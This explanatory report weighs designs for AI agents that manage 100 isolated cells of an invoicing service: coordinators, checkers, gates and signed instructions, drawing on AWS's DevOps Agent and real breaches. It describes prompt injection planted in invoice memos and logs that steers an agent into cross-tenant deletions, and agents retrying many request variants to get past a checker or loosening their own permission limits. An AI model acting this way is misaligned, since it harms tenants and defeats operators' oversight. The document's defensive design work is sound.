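An agent can learn a bad lesson without being attacked. In a case study of service migration in *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (2025), the edit for one service included extra settings that later proved specific to that service. An agent that copied them into its notes would have applied them to every service. An attack is worse. A tenant in cell 12 could plant an instruction in an invoice memo, and the agent could record it as a lesson and carry it into cell 13. Single-cell credentials don't prevent this, because the agent would have a valid credential for cell 13 when it began work there.

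Revising the notes also undermines the arithmetic, because if the agent has changed its method by the fourth wave, the 20 healthy cells from earlier waves tested a different change. The company can avoid this by treating a revised plan as a new change and restarting from the first wave. Restarting takes another three days, so it makes sense to collect several lessons first. Bloomberg's approach helps here. Its central team put each solution into the shared instructions, templates and checks. The team gave newer models more of the editing but never let them take over the checks.

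### Where the sequence breaks down

Moving a tenant from cell 12 to cell 47 doesn't fit the procedure well. The tenant can't enter invoices during the switch, so a one-day bake time in the middle would block invoicing for a day. Waiting after the redirection is easier, because cell 12 can keep the old data for a while, but going back gets harder with every invoice the tenant enters in cell 47, since somebody has to copy it back to cell 12.

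AWS suggests having the control plane coordinate the router and the two cells. This keeps the cells from depending on each other but gives one program authority over both. The company can still benefit from making the moves in sequence, for example by moving one small tenant, waiting a day, and then moving four more.

Data that all cells share poses a different problem, because there is no first cell in which to try a change. Snapstone partly solves this by releasing a new version of the file to a few locations first. This works for a list of suspicious addresses, where it does little harm if two locations disagree for an hour. It works badly for the invoicing company's routing table, because if half the routers send a tenant's invoices to cell 12 and half to cell 47, neither cell has the full set. The company can still change that table one tenant at a time if each row's change takes effect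 everywhere at once.

Staging also leaves old and new versions running at the same time. For three days in the invoicing example, some cells have the new version and up to 99 have the old one. This may not affect cells that share nothing, but anything that deals with several cells has to handle both versions, including the router, the central dashboard and any tenant move from an updated cell to one that hasn't been updated. Rollback can fail for a similar reason. If the new version has saved invoices in a format the old one can't read, restoring the old version makes things worse.

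Amazon tests for this before customers see a change. It puts the new version on one machine in a test environment, leaves the others on the old version for 30 minutes or an hour, and watches for conflicts. Reviewers may also have to confirm that a change can be rolled back. These tests cover a short overlap between two versions, but real rollouts often overlap too. If cell 20 fails while two changes are in progress, the alarm doesn't identify which one is responsible. When the alarm covers all of a team's services, Amazon therefore rolls back every deployment that team has under way in the region.

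Some overlaps last much longer than a few days. Google added Arm alongside x86 instead of replacing it, so its software has to keep working on both types of processor. Bloomberg meant to retire its old build system but has to maintain it alongside the new one until owners act on the undecided C++ edits.

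## The case for a coordinator with narrow privileges

Moving a tenant from cell 12 to cell 47 means changing both cells in a strict order, with the crucial steps only minutes apart. Neither a read-only agent nor one that works on one cell a day can do that. Supporters of a coordinator agree that something has to oversee the whole move, but they argue that overseeing it takes far less authority than carrying it out. The coordinator has to track which tenant is moving, where it is going, and which steps are complete, but it doesn't need to open any invoices or hold a password for either database.

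The coordinator sends requests to the executors, which hold the credentials for their own cells. A *checker* between them, an ordinary program with fixed rules, rejects any request that isn't on a short list of permitted operations. Like the credential service that grants access to one cell at a time, the checker never reads customers' text, so prompt injection can't affect it directly.

### One request from plan to execution

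Suppose the company permits six operations for migrations: copy a tenant's data, pause the tenant's changes, compare checksums, make the new copy authoritative, redirect the tenant's requests, and delete the old copy. An engineer opens a ticket to move tenant 731 from cell 12 to cell 47. Once cell 47 has a first copy of the data, the next step is to pause the tenant's changes.

1. The coordinator sends a request with five fields: the ticket number, the operation (pause), the tenant (731), the cell (12) and the duration (20 minutes).
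2. The checker confirms that the list includes pausing, that the ticket is open and names this tenant and this cell, that the first copy exists, and that 20 minutes is within the maximum.
3. A credential service issues a session credential that can pause tenant 731 in cell 12 and do nothing else.
4. The executor in cell 12 starts the pause and sets a timer that will end it after 20 minutes.
5. The executor returns a status code and the number of the last invoice saved. The checker logs the result, and the coordinator can now request a final copy of the latest invoices.

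If the timer runs out before the switch to cell 47, the checker has to refuse the switch, because the tenant can enter invoices in cell 12 again. Deleting the old copy needs an even stricter rule, which might be to hold the request until a week has passed and a person has approved it.

The executors' replies contain only codes and numbers, which keeps text written by tenants away from the coordinator. If an executor quoted an invoice memo, the coordinator would read it, and a tenant in cell 12 could use the memo to try to steer work in cell 47.

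These six operations are regular enough for the executors to be simple scripts, so the model only chooses the next step. An AI executor makes more sense where the work varies from cell to cell, such as when installations fail for different reasons. Someone could mislead that executor, but its credential would still work in only one cell.

The quickest way to build a migration agent is to give one agent an administrator role in all 100 cells. The difference shows up when something misleads the agent:

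| What the misled agent attempts | Administrator role everywhere | Coordinator with narrow privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the database in cell 47 | Succeeds | Fails, because the list has no such operation |
| Move a tenant nobody asked to move | Succeeds | Fails, because there is no ticket |
| Redirect a tenant before the copy is complete | Succeeds | Fails, because the checksums don't match yet |
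| Stop a tenant's invoicing for a week | Succeeds | Lasts 20 minutes |
| Start a genuine move at the tenant's busiest hour | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row shows a gap. The company could add a rule about busy hours, but somebody has to think of each such rule in advance.

The coordinator's own credentials give it almost no reach, but it can affect any tenant with an open ticket through the executors. Most of the protection in the table therefore depends on the coordinator being unable to open tickets itself.

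A coordinator can also prevent some mistakes that isolated agents would make. AWS gives the example of an automated agent that doubles a program's memory after detecting that the program is restarting because it ran out. This repair is usually reasonable, but it is riskier while engineers are releasing a new version. An executor with access only to its own cell may not have information about the release. A coordinator that schedules both the repair and the release could delay the repair or warn the people responsible.

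### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the problem behind many of these rules. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

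The compiler did what the user asked, without anyone having to trick it. It had some authority of its own and was also acting for a user, but its request to the operating system didn't indicate which authority it was using. The NCSC alludes to this problem when it describes language models as "confusable deputies".

A coordinator acts for many people, so it is exposed to the same fault. Suppose the administrator of tenant 731 asks it to move the tenant and also to delete some leftover data, which belongs to tenant 802. If the executor in cell 12 checks only that the request came from the coordinator, it will delete another customer's invoices.

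The remedy is to attach the originator and the cell to every request and check them at each step. The ticket for tenant 731 covers that tenant in cells 12 and 47. A request to delete tenant 802's data under that ticket fails, regardless of the coordinator's reasoning. The session credential has the same limits, so the deletion would still fail if a bug in the checker let the request through.

Hardy favored *capabilities*, references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler the right to write to the billing file, not just its name, and the user did not have that right. A credential for "tenant 731 in cell 12" works in much the same way.

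The trust policies that tie the DevOps Agent's roles to a customer's own account are a coarser form of this protection. In documentation for its Chinese regions, AWS labels them confused deputy protection. AWS also lets administrators control who may create a task based on the task's source and target Agent Spaces. These spaces identify a team and a group of accounts, which is less exact than a ticket for one tenant.

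Binding doesn't help if the originator is entitled to the harmful action. An engineer responsible for cell 12 might open a ticket about a billing fault there, and text in an invoice memo might lead the coordinator to request deletion of the billing records as the fix. Binding would allow the request because the originator and the cell both match. Only the list of operations, or a person who reads the request, could stop the deletion.

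### Google's safe proxies

Google adopted a similar arrangement for its human engineers years before companies had AI agents. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, opens with an ordinary accident. An engineer wants to shut down a service for maintenance in a group of machines that no longer handles customers' requests, but through a typo, a bad paste or the wrong window, shuts down a group that does. In the next scenario, an engineer or an attacker causes an outage on purpose.

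The problem in both scenarios is that a person can send any command directly to the machines. Google aims to make administrative changes to production services only through automation, safe proxies or audited emergency access. A *proxy* is a program that passes a user's requests on to a system. Google uses its safe proxies to review, approve and run risky commands, and says a company can put a proxy in front of an existing system without substantially changing it.

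If an engineer at the invoicing company means to shut down cell 74, which is empty, but types 47, a proxy can detect that cell 47 is serving 50 tenants and block the request. This check works the same way whether the request comes from an engineer, a thief or a language model, which is the main reason to think the design carries over to agents.

A checker designed for human engineers may work less well for agents. An engineer whose request is refused will usually stop and wonder why, but an agent may try dozens of variations in a minute, and one of them may get through a gap that no person would have found by accident. A checker for agents therefore also needs a limit on the number of requests, and perhaps a rule that suspends the coordinator after a few refusals.

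The approach takes a lot of work to set up. Google lists extensive automation, new safe interfaces and resilient systems for approval by several people among the requirements. A company that already has these can put an agent behind them with fairly little work, while one whose engineers still type commands directly would have to build them first.

According to AWS, since July 2026 its DevOps Agent has run the code it writes in a small isolated machine that serves a single investigation. A proxy of this kind handles the code's calls to AWS and passes on only read-only calls.

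### How AWS's agent makes changes

Until August 2026, the DevOps Agent could change only tickets and support cases. AWS counted this restriction among its safeguards against prompt injection, so adding write access meant replacing it with other safeguards. On August 25, AWS introduced *directed actions*, operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform.

Before the agent can change anything, a customer has to create a special role in each account where it may make changes and turn on a switch for the whole Agent Space. The switch has no effect in accounts without the role. The invoicing company could therefore allow changes in cells 1 to 10 and leave the agent read-only in the other 90.

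Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, set up the feature and followed a change through it. The agent proposes an operation and waits for the operator's approval. It then receives a session credential that covers only the approved operation and the resources involved. AWS's guide, as Takayama quotes it, describes the role in the account as a permission ceiling and "not a standing grant". The agent can assemble the credential only from a list of supported actions that AWS maintains, so the permissions for one change are

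permissions = role's permissions ∩ approved operation ∩ supported actions

AWS also refuses some operations outright, even if the role permits them and the operator approves:

- **Deleting resources**, such as servers, storage buckets and database tables. AWS wants operators to do this with their own credentials.
- **Changing permission boundaries**, which are AWS's way of setting a ceiling on a role. An agent that could change them could loosen its own restrictions.
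- **Passing a role to a service**, for example by starting a server that has a role of its own. An agent that lacked some permission could start a server that had it, and use that server as its confused deputy.

If the invoicing company kept each tenant's data in a separate database, the refusal to delete would stop this agent from finishing a migration. It would have to leave the old copy for a person to remove, which is probably how it should be.

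AWS's activity log links every action and its approval to the operator who gave it. Each write needs its own approval, so a change to all 100 cells would need at least 100 approvals.

With directed actions, unlike in the coordinator design, the agent that proposes a change has also read the logs. An instruction planted in the logs can therefore shape a plan that an operator then approves, as it can in the read-only version. A coordinator that sees only codes and numbers is harder to mislead, but it also knows less about what went wrong.

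Customers can also get their own settings wrong. In October, AWS published a template that creates the role with the right trust policy, including the conditions against confused deputies, "so directed actions no longer fail at credential time". Customers who have to set up a safeguard by hand in 100 accounts can easily make a mistake in a few. In this case, the error at least blocked changes instead of allowing too many.

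### How the ceiling rose between June and August

AWS supplies a ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), for the role in each account. The first version, created on June 23, allowed only ten named actions, such as resizing a group of servers, editing an alarm or changing a database's settings. On August 19, six days before directed actions launched, AWS replaced the ten with a rule that allows every action on every resource, except in nine services that mostly manage identities, accounts and the sharing of resources. Eight exceptions restore some harmless actions in those services, such as listing roles.

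| Does the policy itself allow the role to ... | June 23 | August 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Change a database's settings? | Yes | Yes |
| Add a network route? | No | Yes |
| Read the files in a storage bucket? | No | Yes |
| Delete a database? | No | Yes, though the agent refuses |
| Create a new role? | No | No |

Takayama found the August policy rather broad compared with the careful limits AWS had placed on reading. AWS answers that the agent never has all the permissions the policy allows, because each session credential covers only one approved operation. That is true as long as the other layers work, but the policy's limits are there in case another layer fails, for instance because of a bug in the program that builds the session credentials. Under the June policy, such a bug could expose ten kinds of setting in the account, while under the August policy only the agent's own refusals would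 protect the databases.

Customers can write a narrower policy than the default. An operation outside that policy fails even if the operator approves it. A company that knows which operations it wants seems to have little reason to accept the default.

Takayama's trial suggests why AWS wanted to let the agent do more. Using a demonstration system from AWS, Takayama first deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan to restore the rule, but couldn't carry it out. The August policy allowed adding such a rule, but AWS's list of supported actions didn't include it. AWS may have left it out because a careless firewall rule can open a database to the whole internet.

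Takayama then tried a scenario in which a private network had lost its route to the internet. This time the agent asked for approval to add the route, Takayama approved it, and the application recovered. The June policy didn't allow adding routes, so this repair would have failed two months earlier. AWS could have permitted it by adding an eleventh action to the policy's list.

The two repairs in the demonstration system show that the supported list works as a limit separate from the role. They also show a drawback of such a limit, since it blocked a fairly ordinary repair. But two demonstration repairs can't show how reliable the feature is, and neither tested whether an attacker could get around it.

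AWS has kept extending the feature. AWS's *Document history* (2026) records that in November the agent gained more actions in outside tools such as GitHub and PagerDuty. In the same month, customers became able to connect all or part of their organization to an Agent Space. The invoicing company therefore doesn't have to connect 100 accounts one by one, but this also means that nobody has to decide for each account whether the agent belongs there. Since December 2, operators have been able to run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it partway and roll back its changes.

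### Binding an approval to its evidence

A genuine approval can go out of date when the facts behind it change. Suppose an engineer approves the switch to cell 47 at 9:00, the pause ends at 9:05, and by 9:10 the tenant has entered three new invoices in cell 12.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, a proposal from June, deal with this by tying each approval to the evidence for it. Their agent has no standing credentials and can only propose. They follow one proposal, a new firewall rule meant to end an outage, through the whole system:

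1. A program turns the proposal into a *contract*, which states the operation in a fixed form: open port 443 on a particular firewall group, and delete the rule to undo the change.
2. Another program gathers the evidence, namely the slow response times, the current firewall settings and the incident ticket. It computes a short fingerprint of all this, which would change if any of the evidence did.
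3. A scoring program rates the possible consequences. This change scores 8.5, which puts it in the highest class that the system can still approve.
4. Changes in that class need votes from several independent validators and signatures from human operators. Each vote and signature covers both the contract and the fingerprint.
5. If all the requirements are met, the system issues a signed certificate, which is valid for a limited time.
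6. A separate program, the *broker*, is the only one that can change the infrastructure. It checks the certificate, confirms that nobody has revoked it, and compares the current state of the firewall with the evidence.
7. The broker makes the change, and a permanent log records the result alongside the certificate.

The sixth step would catch the three new invoices if the evidence included the number of the last invoice. The broker also refuses high-risk changes if it has lost contact with the service that announces revocations. In a separate example, the agent proposes opening the remote login port to the entire internet, and a security validator vetoes the change.

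The consequence score is a weighted sum:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the blast radius, P the extra privileges the action needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I how hard the action is to reverse, and U the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers set the weights α to η by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgments. Restarting a program that stores nothing needs only automatic policy checks, rolling back a software version also needs the validators, and deleting audit logs is forbidden.

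In a sum like this, several low scores can mask one serious risk. With equal weights, permanently deleting one tenant's records (B = 1, I = 5) scores the same as a harmless restart that touches many cells (B = 5, I = 1). He and Yu partly guard against this by basing some requirements on the type of action, so a low score can't remove them. The invoicing company should do the same for deletion.

He and Yu also point out that steps that look reasonable individually can be disastrous together. In their example, an agent asks to change the firewall, add servers, replace database passwords, restore an older software version and export logs. Together these steps might expose a private service, break logins, bring back a security hole and leak personal data. A checker that looks at one request at a time could approve all five, so it also needs to consider what the agent has already done under the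 same ticket.

The evidence for the system is preliminary. He and Yu built a prototype that ran on one workstation and made its changes to simulated cloud services. Three experts labeled 500 contracts with the correct decisions, and the team ran the full set five times, for 2,500 attempts.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Agreement with experts on the required level of checking | 96.8% |
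| Reduction in human approvals compared with approving everything | 68.2% |
| Typical delay, automatic policy check only | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Typical delay with validators | 185 milliseconds |

The delays are tiny compared with the time a person takes to read a request, so the automatic part of such a checker needn't slow down a migration. The safety figure is harder to interpret. If it refers to all attempts, it means ten unsafe admissions, which could be the same two contracts getting through in all five runs. The figure also depends on how many of the 500 contracts were unsafe. Testing a fixed set of contracts also doesn't show how the checker would handle an attacker who studies it and keeps trying.

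He and Yu describe how their system differs from ordinary permissions, human approval and other controls, but they don't run them on the same contracts. Their four case studies are hypothetical scenarios, including the export of regulated data and an AI cloud whose operator keeps local control of policies and credentials.

They acknowledge that an authorized source can sign false evidence if an attacker has taken it over. So a certificate wouldn't stop the original invoices in cell 12 from being deleted because of a false report that the copy in cell 47 is good. A second, independent comparison of the two copies before deletion would be a better defense than another signature.

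### What belongs on the list

An operation is narrow only if the checker can limit its details, such as the tenant, the cell and the duration. The number of operations on a list is therefore a poor measure of how narrow the list is. "Run this script" is a single operation, but it permits everything a script can do. The June policy's ten actions included updating a CloudFormation stack, which can change many resources at once.

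In December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that may help companies write such rules. It turns plain-language instructions into rules that a program can check separately from the model, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that Greenlight enforces the rules outside the environment where the agent runs, and that it can derive rules from a company's existing processes, its security policies and its agents' past behavior. If an agent has been using more access than it needs, a rule derived from its past behavior will permit the excess, so a person should review the rules before they take effect.

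ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity. Requests can't be bound to their originators without such identities. If the coordinator works under an engineer's login, cell 47 cannot distinguish the coordinator's requests from the engineer's.

Delta Air Lines, which helped AWS develop Greenlight, has built its own gateway that can block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat. The invoicing company could use something similar to cut off a coordinator in the middle of a move. Without the timer in cell 12, the tenant's invoicing would then stay paused.

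A short list of permitted operations works well for migration because every move uses the same six. An infrastructure-wide change may need only two, one to install an approved version in a named cell and one to restore the previous version. The checker can also enforce the rollout waves. For analytics, the list might contain a few fixed calculations whose results leave the cell as totals.

Incident response is the hardest task to fit into a list of permitted operations. Revoking a stolen credential is easy to define in advance, and the coordinator could send that operation to all 100 executors at once. But an unfamiliar failure may need a repair that nobody thought to permit, as Takayama's missing firewall rule did. Adding every conceivable repair to the list would gradually turn the coordinator back into an administrator. Google kept audited emergency access for its own engineers alongside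 the automation and the proxies, so that a person can still act when no permitted operation fits.

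## The case that a coordinator puts every customer at risk again

The invoicing company runs 100 separate copies of its system so that no single failure can harm all 5,000 tenants. Opponents of a coordinator argue that it makes such a failure possible again. Anything that can direct work in every copy is shared by all of them, so a bug in it, or a thief who controls it, can harm them all at once.

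Supporters answer that the coordinator has few privileges of its own. Opponents reply that narrow permissions only move the risk to whatever enforces them, in this case the checker and the credential service, which serve all 100 cells. A thief who takes over the credential service doesn't need the coordinator. An employee who can edit the checker's list can add any operation to it. If the company installs another program to watch the checker, that program is shared too.

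Suppose a company has 100 cells of 50 tenants each, and attackers have an independent 1% chance each year of taking over any given cell. The company then loses one cell, or 50 tenants, a year on average. Adding a coordinator with full control of every cell and the same 1% chance of a takeover roughly doubles that average loss. The bigger change is that the chance of losing every tenant in one year rises to 1%. Without the coordinator, that would take 100 separate break-ins, which is practically impossible. To make up for this added risk, the coordinator would have to be much harder to break into than a cell, even though it is a far more attractive target.

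The company already relies on some systems with authority across cells, though. Its control plane can remove cells, its deployment pipeline installs code in all of them, and AWS's permission system controls which credentials work. A coordinator that can only submit requests to the existing pipeline adds much less risk than one with its own credentials for every cell.

### Four failures of shared authority

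Recent security failures show how far the damage can spread. An AI agent's own judgment didn't cause any of them, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would misuse its authority. They are better evidence of what happens once an attacker has that authority.

Microsoft's Entra ID manages logins and permissions for organizations, each a separate tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have given an attacker full control of almost any tenant. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented credentials, called actor tokens, to act on behalf of users. An old interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from.

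The flaw exposed every Entra tenant, except probably those in national clouds, which sign their tokens with separate keys. It has the maximum severity score of 10 in MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-55241* (2025). Customers couldn't have protected themselves by changing a setting, because actor tokens bypassed the access policies that customers control. Microsoft fixed the flaw within three days of Mollema's report and told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse. That is somewhat reassuring, but an intruder could have read a tenant's directory through this interface without leaving a record in the tenant's logs.

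In the Drift case, attackers did steal data. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, and many customers had connected it to their Salesforce records. Salesloft held the tokens for these connections, so, as SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out, a break-in at Salesloft's cloud account was also a break-in at its customers' Salesforce systems. Most customers had probably thought of Drift as just another approved app.

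*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts to August 8–18, 2025. The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google's security team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The attackers used Drift's stored tokens, and the theft didn't depend on any decision by its chatbot.

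The attackers did less damage through Drift's email connection. Its tokens opened only the Google email accounts that customers had specifically connected, and the attackers used them on a very small number of accounts. Narrow permissions therefore limited the harm within each customer, even though the tokens were stolen from one place.

In a more recent case, a single credential worked for many customers. ConnectWise sells software to the outside IT firms that smaller companies hire. Its Cloud Backup application could read and write data in every Microsoft 365 tenant whose administrator had approved it. In October 2026 attackers used a stolen copy of the application's credential to sign in to those tenants. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company, confirmed break-ins at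 162 tenants. Huntress also found sign-in attempts at nearly 1,000 tenants, more than 300 of them successful.

Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted attempts against more than 2,250 tenants, and that most of the attempts failed. The attackers made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. At that rate, trying each tenant once would take less than 50 seconds. The AI agents in this case worked for the attackers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) says the group used an AI tool called ARTEX to speed up the attack.

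The attack on Stryker, a US medical technology company, shows the same problem inside one organization. On March 11, 2026, attackers erased data from thousands of employees' devices by misusing Microsoft Intune, which Stryker used to manage them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who put the number at almost 80,000. The attackers claimed more than 200,000. The attack disrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping badly enough to materially affect the quarter's earnings.

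Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) says the damage stayed within the company's internal Microsoft systems. Its medical products kept working, including services it ran on AWS and Google's cloud. Stryker first said it had found no malware, then corrected this on March 23 after investigators identified a malicious file that hid the attackers' activity but couldn't spread. The attack is evidence for both sides, because one management system could erase devices across the company, but the attackers who controlled it couldn't get into systems that Stryker had kept separate.

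For the invoicing company, the Drift and ConnectWise cases suggest that splitting up credentials isn't enough. Drift had separate tokens for its customers and ConnectWise had one credential for all of its own, but in both cases a theft at the supplier exposed hundreds of organizations. If a coordinator keeps 100 single-cell passwords in one database, a thief who copies the database can enter every cell. Issuing a temporary credential for each operation is safer because there is no stored collection to steal, but whoever controls the credential service can still create any credentials they want.

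### How much a compromised coordinator can harm

Supporters of a coordinator can reply that its reach is different from its blast radius. A coordinator may be able to reach all 5,000 tenants, but the harm can be much smaller if cells can refuse its requests, if something limits its pace, or if the company can undo its actions.

The best evidence that refusal works comes from Okta, a company that sells login software. Okta also used Drift, but the attackers failed when they tried its tokens because Okta accepted them only from an approved range of network addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says the same controls protected it a few months later, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. According to CyberScoop, few companies had such a restriction because setting it up is laborious and requires help from every supplier. The invoicing company would find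 it easier to set up because it controls both the coordinator and the cells.

But an address check stops only a stolen credential used from somewhere else. If an attacker takes over the coordinator's own machine, or misleads the coordinator through text it reads, the requests still come from the right address. The cell also has to check the request itself, for example by confirming that there is an open ticket for that tenant.

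The system that refuses must also be independent of the one that has failed. Okta's restriction held because the attackers had broken into Drift, not into the system that enforced the restriction. Entra customers also had access policies, but the flaw was in the identity system itself and bypassed them. If the invoicing company's cells rely on the coordinator for ticket status, their refusals won't protect customers from an attacker who has taken over the coordinator.

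The company can use a *gate*, a small program outside the coordinator, to limit how quickly the coordinator can enter cells. Suppose a thief takes over a coordinator with administrator roles in all 100 cells and starts deleting invoices. Without a gate, the thief can attack all 5,000 tenants at once, but a gate that opens at most five cells an hour limits the thief to up to 250 tenants in the first hour.

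This protection runs out after 20 hours, when the gate has opened all 100 cells. A pace limit therefore helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. In the ConnectWise case, the main series of sign-ins that Huntress found began at 06:13 UTC on October 15. ConnectWise said it had seen no successful activity since 05:00 on October 17, about 47 hours later, according to Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk*. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens 12 days after the first known thefts. At five cells an hour, a thief could have reached every tenant of the invoicing company during either delay.

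A better gate would also stop after a fixed number of cells, say ten, until a person who isn't using the coordinator allows more:

| Time until someone stops the thief | No gate | Five cells an hour | Five cells an hour, stopping after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5,000 tenants | 250 | 250 |
| 3 hours | 5,000 | 750 | 500 |
| 12 hours | 5,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 47 hours | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 |

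These figures assume that the coordinator can't get around the gate. If it keeps its administrator passwords, a thief can use them directly and ignore the limit, so the passwords have to stay behind the gate. The person who approves more cells also has to check what happened in the first ten, because otherwise the stop only adds a short delay.

Undoing the harm is the least dependable of the three protections. The company can restore deleted invoices from a backup, provided the coordinator couldn't delete the backup too, but it can't take back invoices that a thief has copied. Attackers may also leave themselves another way in. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that, at one customer, a ConnectWise application added passwords valid until 2028 to two other applications. Canceling the stolen credential wouldn't have removed them. ConnectWise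 acknowledged that disabling its connections didn't reverse earlier changes, and it couldn't see into customers' tenants to check for any.

Customers also couldn't restore data from Cloud Backup while ConnectWise had it switched off, even though the company found no sign that anyone had accessed the stored backups. The invoicing company may have to switch off its coordinator just when it needs its backups, so each cell should be able to restore its own data without the coordinator.

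### Whether the gate is just another coordinator

All 100 cells share the gate, so opponents can raise the same objection to it. But the cells already share the router, which AWS calls a single point of failure and doesn't try to eliminate. AWS recommends making this layer as thin as possible, with little business logic, so that engineers can understand its behavior and test it thoroughly.

A gate can be about as simple. It needs a list of the cells it has opened in the past hour and a count of those opened since a person last approved more. When a request arrives for a cell that isn't on the list, the gate opens the cell only if the list has fewer than five entries and the count is below ten. It doesn't need a language model, the contents of any invoice, or a description of the coordinator's task.

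The checker is harder to keep simple because it has to process tickets, checksums and time limits. That is a good reason to run the gate as a separate program. If a bug in the checker lets a bad request through, the gate still limits how many cells the coordinator can enter.

A gate is safer than a router during an outage. Customers can't reach their cells if the router stops, but they can keep entering invoices if the gate stops and refuses everything, because only administrative work halts. The gate is more dangerous if an attacker takes it over along with the credential service behind it, because the attacker can then obtain permission to delete databases in any cell. An attacker who took over the router could misdirect or block requests, but a router doesn't need that permission.

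AWS also recommends dividing the router into cells, and the invoicing company could do the same with its gate. If it ran ten gates, each with its own credential service for ten cells, a thief who took over one gate could reach only 500 tenants. Each gate could open one cell every two hours, which keeps the total at five an hour. However, if one engineer can install and update all ten gates alone, a thief with that engineer's login could again reach every tenant. To reduce that risk, the company could require two people to approve each update, and could install it on one gate at a time.

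Even then, the company's cells would depend on AWS's permission system, and the Entra flaw shows that a fault in such a system can expose almost everyone who uses it. The Entra flaw also supports the case for simplicity, because it combined an old interface with undocumented tokens that skipped most of the usual controls. The company ultimately has to trust some component, but it can choose one that is small and rarely changes. That answers much of the objection to a coordinator behind a gate, but not the objection to one that holds administrator roles in every cell.

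### Cells that fetch and check their own instructions

Some opponents would remove the coordinator's access to the cells altogether. In their design, no credential held outside a cell can change it. Each cell fetches its instructions from a shared store and decides whether to follow them.

The instructions carry *digital signatures*. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. To install a new version in cell 12, the company would do the following:

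1. Two engineers sign an instruction to install version 8.2 in cell 12. It has a serial number, 418, and expires on Friday at noon.
2. A program puts the instruction in the store, which the cells can read but not change.
3. Cell 12 checks the store every few minutes and fetches the instruction.
4. It confirms that both signatures are valid, that the instruction names cell 12 and hasn't expired, that it hasn't already carried out number 418, and that installing a version is on its own list of permitted operations.
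5. A local program installs the version, using a credential that never leaves the cell, and publishes a status code.

An AI agent could draft the instruction and read the status codes, but it couldn't sign anything, because being able to sign would make it a coordinator again.

The signed text has to include the cell's name, and the cell has to check that name. Otherwise an instruction meant for one cell could work in another. The Entra flaw came from a similar failure to check which tenant a token belonged to.

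This design reduces the shared authority but doesn't eliminate it:

| What an attacker takes over | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The agent | Draft a harmful instruction and hope that two engineers sign it |
| The store | Withhold instructions, including urgent security fixes |
| One engineer's key | Nothing without the other key |
| Both keys | Order any permitted operation in any cell |
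| The source of the cells' checking program | Anything, in every cell that installs the altered program |

AWS's router already works partly this way. In one version, the control plane writes the map of tenants and cells to a storage bucket, and the router loads it into memory. If the bucket or the control plane fails, the router keeps using the map in memory. Cells that fetch their instructions from a store would likewise keep serving customers if the store went down.

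A signed instruction can still be wrong, because the signature only proves who approved it. If all 100 cells fetch the same faulty instruction within a few minutes, they can fail together, as has happened when companies copied other data everywhere at once. Each instruction should therefore name only the cells in one wave, and the engineers should sign the next one only after the bake time.

Fetching works better for software updates, where each cell can work alone, than for migration. Before cell 47 takes over tenant 731, it needs confirmation that cell 12 has stopped accepting the tenant's invoices. Cell 12 could publish a signed statement with the number of the last invoice, and cell 47 could fetch it. But if each cell checks the store only every five minutes, a few such exchanges could use up most of a 20-minute pause.

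### Human operators under two-person approval

Another alternative is to leave cross-cell changes to people and require two of them to agree. A week after the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organizations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions in Intune, such as erasing devices. It also recommended limiting what each administrator can do and which users and devices they can manage. An administrator for one office then could not erase another office's laptops.

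Replacing an agent with a person doesn't by itself answer the objection. A person with administrator roles in all 100 cells is as much a shared authority as a coordinator with the same roles. People are harder to mislead with text hidden in an invoice memo, but attackers can still take over their accounts. According to TechRadar's unnamed source, the Stryker attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create another with wider powers.

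The protection comes mainly from the second approval, and only if an attacker can't supply it. An intruder who can create administrators might create the second approver too. CISA therefore recommends also requiring a second approval for changes to administrators' roles and the system's configuration. The invoicing company would have to require one for changes to the approval rule itself as well, or one person could switch it off.

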